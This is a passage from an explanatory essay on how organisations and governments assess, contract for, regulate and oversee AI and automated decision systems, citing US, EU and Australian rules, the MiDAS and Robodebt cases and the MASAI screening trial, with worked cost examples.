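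The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it is sensible that a company should answer for what its chatbot tells customers, just as it does for the rest of its website. Liability raises the share of the loss that the company bears, but few people will go to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars. If one in twenty affected customers does and wins only the amount lost, the company bears 5% of the total loss. In the first worked example of the adoption rule, the worse system stayed profitable until the organisation bore 62.5% of the loss. Class actions and fines can close some of that gap.

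Strict liability can also discourage companies from adopting useful systems, and insurance could reduce this effect. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 firms, with a language model making their decisions. When firms could buy insurance, fewer went bankrupt and 84% were using AI by the end, compared with 75% when they couldn't. But the simulation held moral hazard constant, so it can't show whether insured firms would become more careless. Premiums that depend on test results would give them a reason to stay careful.

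Appeals have the same weakness as lawsuits. In Michigan, they corrected only about a tenth of the fraud findings that MiDAS is known to have got wrong. Agencies therefore need to check a random sample of unchallenged decisions, and reopen similar cases when an appeal exposes a general fault. This costs money, but it could avoid the expense of a refund programme ten years later.

### Contracts and consultation

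A buyer can make the seller bear some of the cost of failure by paying for results. In memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), the White House's Office of Management and Budget encourages American federal agencies to do this. It also warns them to consider whether the measures in a contract reflect what the agency wants.

That warning is important because sellers will aim at whatever earns them money. In the earlier customer service example, making it harder to reach a person raised the number of calls that stayed with the bot from 400 to 700. If the supplier had been paid for each of those calls, it would have earned 75% more without solving any more problems.

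Other terms in OMB's memorandum are harder to game. Agencies that run independent tests must use their own data, which the seller shouldn't be able to see. OMB also encourages contracts that require sellers to restore the previous version if a new one falls short, and suggests that agencies decide in advance what would justify ending use of the system.

Consulting staff costs little by comparison and can reveal problems like the rising workload at Commonwealth Bank before they lead to a dispute.

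### What the law requires

| Rules | Testing or scrutiny | Comparison with the incumbent process |
|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Tests before launch and monitoring afterwards, for high-impact AI | Yes, but it can be qualitative |
| EU AI Act | Tests against measures and thresholds fixed beforehand, for high-risk AI | None |
| Australian Royal Commission's recommendations | Experts can examine the rules and algorithms, and a public body can audit them | None |

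The American rules come closest to requiring a proper comparison. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before launch, an agency must assess the expected benefit "as compared to existing agency processes". Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. People affected must have access to human review and, when appropriate, an appeal.

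However, the comparison doesn't have to cover error rates, and an agency could instead point to lower costs or describe the benefits in words. Small, short pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements that would seriously obstruct critical work. The definition of AI also excludes systems that follow only rules written by people, so it wouldn't cover a federal version of Robodebt or MiDAS.

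Agencies also have some freedom to decide what counts as high-impact. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised that most hiring AI falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). OPM reasoned that when an official independently reviews and adopts the AI's work, that review is the justification for the decision. It was trying to help agencies it considered overly cautious. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that summaries and recommendations about a job applicant will still influence the outcome, but without the required safeguards.

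The European Commission's *Article 9* requires developers of high-risk AI systems to test them against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". This prevents developers from choosing a favourable measure afterwards, but a system could meet its threshold and still do worse than the people it replaces. The Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use such a system to assign competent people to oversee it, to monitor it, and to suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using one at work, though this article doesn't require employers to consult them.

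Most of these duties don't apply yet. Under the amendment that took effect in July 2026, the rules for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and access to essential services start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

Australia's Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions. Agencies would have to explain in plain language how the automation works, give people a clear way to seek a review, and let independent experts examine the rules. The government accepted the idea and began consulting on a framework in late 2024. From 10 December 2026, a separate change to privacy law will require agencies and many companies to disclose when they use computer programs to make, or substantially help to make, decisions that could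 significantly affect people.

These Australian measures cover simple automation as well as machine learning, which is an advantage over the American definition. They would have made income averaging easier to discover and challenge, but they don't require an agency to show that its new process is at least as accurate as the old one.

### The limits of human oversight

Rules often rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people are often unable to do what the policies expect, because they defer to bad advice or override good advice. He also argued that the promise of oversight makes flawed systems seem acceptable and lets agencies and sellers blame the person overseeing them. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce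 evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public has a say in whether to approve it.

Staff shortages make the problem worse. At a conference in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture, said that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the government no longer had the resources (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He would instead give agents minimal privileges and monitor them continuously. Limiting what an agent can do is useful, but network monitoring may not reveal that an agent has refused someone a loan for a bad reason.

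The MASAI trial is evidence that oversight can work, since radiologists using AI did at least as well as pairs of radiologists without it. It is also the kind of evidence Green asks for, because it tested the people and the software together.

An organisation can run a smaller check by secretly inserting known errors into the reviewers' work to see how many they catch, in a setting where the errors can't harm anyone. Suppose the software gets 6% of cases wrong and reviewers catch 30% of the errors. The final error rate is 4.2%, slightly worse than the 4% for staff working alone. Reviewers would have to catch a third of the errors to match that, even if they never changed a correct answer.

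### The cost of delay

Testing a good system delays its benefits, and a safeguard can be too expensive even if it improves results. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* finds, in a model of the British breast screening programme, that replacing both human readers with AI is probably the most cost-effective option. It would save the health service about £26 million a year, or 13% of the programme's spending. Keeping both readers and adding AI would bring the largest health gains, but not enough to justify the cost.

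The researchers urge caution about those savings, and the gains in accuracy might shrink in routine use. Reading by AI alone also goes well beyond what MASAI tested. But waiting could mean losing large benefits, which a regulator will overlook if it considers only the harm from bad systems.

How much testing is worthwhile depends on how long it takes. Suppose a system has a 95% chance of saving $1 a case and a 5% chance of losing $3 a case. At 100,000 cases a year, adopting it immediately is worth an average of $80,000 a year. A perfect test would raise that to $95,000 by preventing adoption in the bad case. Over five years, before the cost of testing, immediate adoption is worth $400,000, adoption after a perfect two-week test about $471,000, and adoption after a perfect one-year test $380,000. A longer test would be justified if the system were worse or less certain, or if it could cause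 irreversible harm.

A randomised rollout reduces the conflict. Half the cases get the new system immediately, the other half stay with the existing process for comparison, and the organisation expands or stops the rollout according to a rule it set beforehand.

### Agents that change every few months

The MASAI trial enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026. It used version 1.7 of its software, but version 2.1 was out by the time the result was published. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that the newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers in a group of Norwegian women, compared with 87.1% for the older version, but was no better at flagging interval cancers. A change like this can alter which mammograms get a second reader, so the trial's results may not apply exactly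 to the newer version.

An organisation can test an AI agent by building a private set of whole tasks, measuring how well people do them, and running every new version of the agent on the set before it handles real work. This is better than a five-year trial, whose results would be mostly out of date by the time it finished. Measuring human performance is the expensive part, but the results remain usable until the work changes. The agent should do the tasks in a copy of the organisation's systems, where a wrong refund or email has no consequences. The organisation also needs to replace some tasks regularly, or the test will gradually stop resembling the work.

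Having humans continue to handle a random share of cases is useful with agents too, because it can reveal problems that the stored tasks miss. Spending caps and required approval for actions that can't be undone are also useful, because they limit the damage whichever model is running. The organisation can relax these limits one type of action at a time as results come in.

Contracts should require the seller to announce changes before they take effect. They should also say how long the seller will keep running the previous version, because a right to return to it is useless after that. Otherwise, the organisation may have to choose between a new version it hasn't tested and a manual process its staff no longer remember. Liability applies whichever version is running, so an organisation that pays for the harm its agent does to other people has a reason to repeat the tests after every update,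 including those the seller describes as minor.
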